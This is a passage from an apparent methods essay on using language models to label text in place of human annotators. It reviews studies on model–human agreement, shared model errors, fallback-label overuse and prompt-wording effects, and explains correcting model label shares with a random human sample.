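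### Can language models replace the annotators?

Language models are far cheaper than any of these designs. Wang and colleagues paid between $0.05 and $8.97 per 1,000 posts for six models from 2024 and 2025. At those prices, one pass through the 10,000 messages would cost between 50 cents and $90. Even ten passes would cost less than the menu design with human annotators, so using a model would save money if its labels are good enough.

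#### Comparisons with individual coders

The most favourable evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and the three researchers worked from the same instructions, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with people. On the other seven tasks, the average between people was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with people.

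The 165 crowdworkers, who labelled 20 texts from each task, agreed with the researchers less than the models did. A team therefore has good reason to choose a recent model over an untrained crowd, at least for yes-or-no questions.

Texts that were difficult for people were also difficult for models. On the tasks with higher agreement, a model matched a person on about 89% of the texts on which the other two people agreed, and on 66% of those on which they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or rules, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence.

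That conclusion is reasonable for a single coder with no more training than the coders in the study. The comparison probably understates what a trained team could achieve, as the paper acknowledges. It also didn't include long lists of classes. On the harder tasks, a model that only matched an individual coder was still not very reliable.

#### Comparisons with a human majority

Wang and colleagues compared models with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The table gives Cohen's kappa for four of their five classes. It omits sensationalism, for which the paper prints the same six model scores as for satire, probably by mistake.

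| Class | Two people | Two models | Model and human majority | Expected if all errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.60 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.51 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.44 |

Models agreed with one another much more than people did, and the paper counts this in their favour. Random human errors could explain part of the gap, since they lower agreement with everyone. The last column estimates how closely a model would match the human majority if people and models were trying to give the same answers and differed only through random slips. If h is the kappa between two people and m the kappa between two models, treating kappa as a correlation gives

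expected kappa = √(m × 3h / (1 + 2h))

The real figures are lower for every class. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the models shared an interpretation that people didn't. It doesn't show whose interpretation was better.

#### Why models can agree and be wrong

Models may share errors because they learned from similar text and follow the same instructions. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven models label 1,000 items from each of four public datasets with known answers. On AG News, which has four news topics, the models' alpha was 0.90, but their majority vote matched the published label for only 87.4% of items.

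The models were right 86% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the eleven would have been right more than 99% of the time. In practice, the ten extra models added about one percentage point. Some of the published labels may be wrong, since a story about a software company's profits could belong under business or technology. Even so, the models' agreement didn't predict how closely they matched the published labels, which a user of the dataset would be trying to reproduce.

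Agreement with the majority was also a poor guide to which model to use. The model that agreed most often did so on 97.4% of the items and was right on 86.2%. The most accurate model was right on 91.3% but ranked second to last in agreement. A team without reference labels might well have discarded it as an outlier.

The number of classes didn't determine how well the models did. On DBpedia, which has 14 distinct classes such as company, animal and album, alpha was 0.93 and the majority label was right 98.5% of the time. On SciCite, whose three classes are reasons for citing a paper, alpha was 0.68 with detailed definitions and 0.57 with class names alone. All four datasets are old and public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Results on a team's own topics could therefore be worse.

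#### Overusing "other" and "neutral"

Telling models what to do when they are unsure can produce misleading agreement. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm, and told them to choose "other", "neutral" or "no" in unclear cases. On the comments that all four models labelled, Fleiss' kappa was 0.56 for sentiment, 0.41 for topic and about 0 for sarcasm, although more than 96% of the sarcasm labels were "no".

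People labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. The table shows how many comments received each label.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Topic: national | 96 | 191 | 47 | 51 | 27 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Sarcasm: yes | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Three of the four models overused the fallback classes. Pramanik and colleagues describe the problem as common to all the models, but Claude used "other" and "neutral" much less often than people did. It labeled nearly as many comments sarcastic as people did, though they may not be the same comments. Pramanik and colleagues plausibly attribute the overuse to the instructions, but they tested only one set, so the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from the models' own tendencies.

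Each model labelled a separate quarter of the 58,000 comments, so a comment's label depends partly on which model received it. Claude chose "national" seven times as often as Grok did on the same 500 comments. A team that uses several models should first have all of them label a shared sample, and should offer "can't tell" as a separate answer so that "other" doesn't include comments the models couldn't classify.

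#### Voting over reworded instructions

Even a single model's labels can change when the instructions change slightly. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote twenty versions of the same instructions for sorting 500 questions into six classes by the kind of answer they call for. Depending on the wording, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024.

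Liu then took the majority vote over several versions. With GPT-4o mini, two single versions gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while two majority votes, each over ten versions, agreed 95% of the time. The groups of ten were drawn from only twenty versions, so they may overlap, which would make the votes agree more often than votes over entirely new wordings. Voting over ten versions also raised average accuracy by about 9%, but it cost ten times as much.

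Voting helps only with errors that change with the wording. On a second task, rating the truth of political claims on a six-step scale, the models chose the exact rating only about 30% of the time, and accuracy hardly depended on the wording. Voting would make such answers more consistent without making them right. Liu therefore recommends the method for making results reproducible but warns against treating consistency as proof of correctness.

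### Correcting model labels with a human sample

A team that needs only the share of messages on each topic can combine cheap model labels with a small human sample. Nakamura and colleagues build on this approach, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The model labels every message, and people label a random sample. The average difference between the two in the sample then corrects the model's total:

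corrected share = model's share of all messages + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 12% of the 10,000 messages as health. In a random sample of 500, people label 45 messages (9%) as health and the model labels 60 (12%). The model's share is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the messages is 12% − 3% = 9%.

The human sample alone would also give 9%, but with a wider margin of error. If the model's labels differ from the human labels on 25 of the 500 messages, the margin is 1.9 percentage points with the model's labels and 2.5 without them. The team would need about 830 human labels to get a 1.9-point margin without the model. If one person labels each message in 28 seconds, the 500 labels cost about $60.

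A better model makes the margin smaller, and a worse one can make it larger than it would be with the human sample alone. With this formula, the model helps only if it differs from people on fewer than about p(1 − p) of the messages, where p is the topic's prevalence. This threshold is about 8% of messages for the health topic but only 1% for a topic with 1% prevalence. If the model differs from people more often than this, the team can give its labels less weight or leave them out.

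The sample has to be random. Reviewing only the messages that several models disagree on is a good way to find unclear rules, but it misses the mistakes the models share. A team can still review disputed messages more often than others if it records each message's chance of selection and weights the message accordingly.

The method treats human labels as correct, so it reproduces any mistakes that people make. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range when some texts have more than one defensible label. If 9% of messages are clearly about health and another 6% could reasonably be labeled either way, the share about health lies between 9% and 15%. They first estimate how many messages are ambiguous from disagreement among models, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

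The correction also applies only to totals and other summary figures. The team knows that the model labelled too many messages as health, but not which ones, so the individual labels are no better for training or testing another model. If 1% of messages belong to a topic, a random sample of 500 contains only about five examples, so people still have to label far more messages, or search for examples with known sampling weights, to measure that topic accurately.
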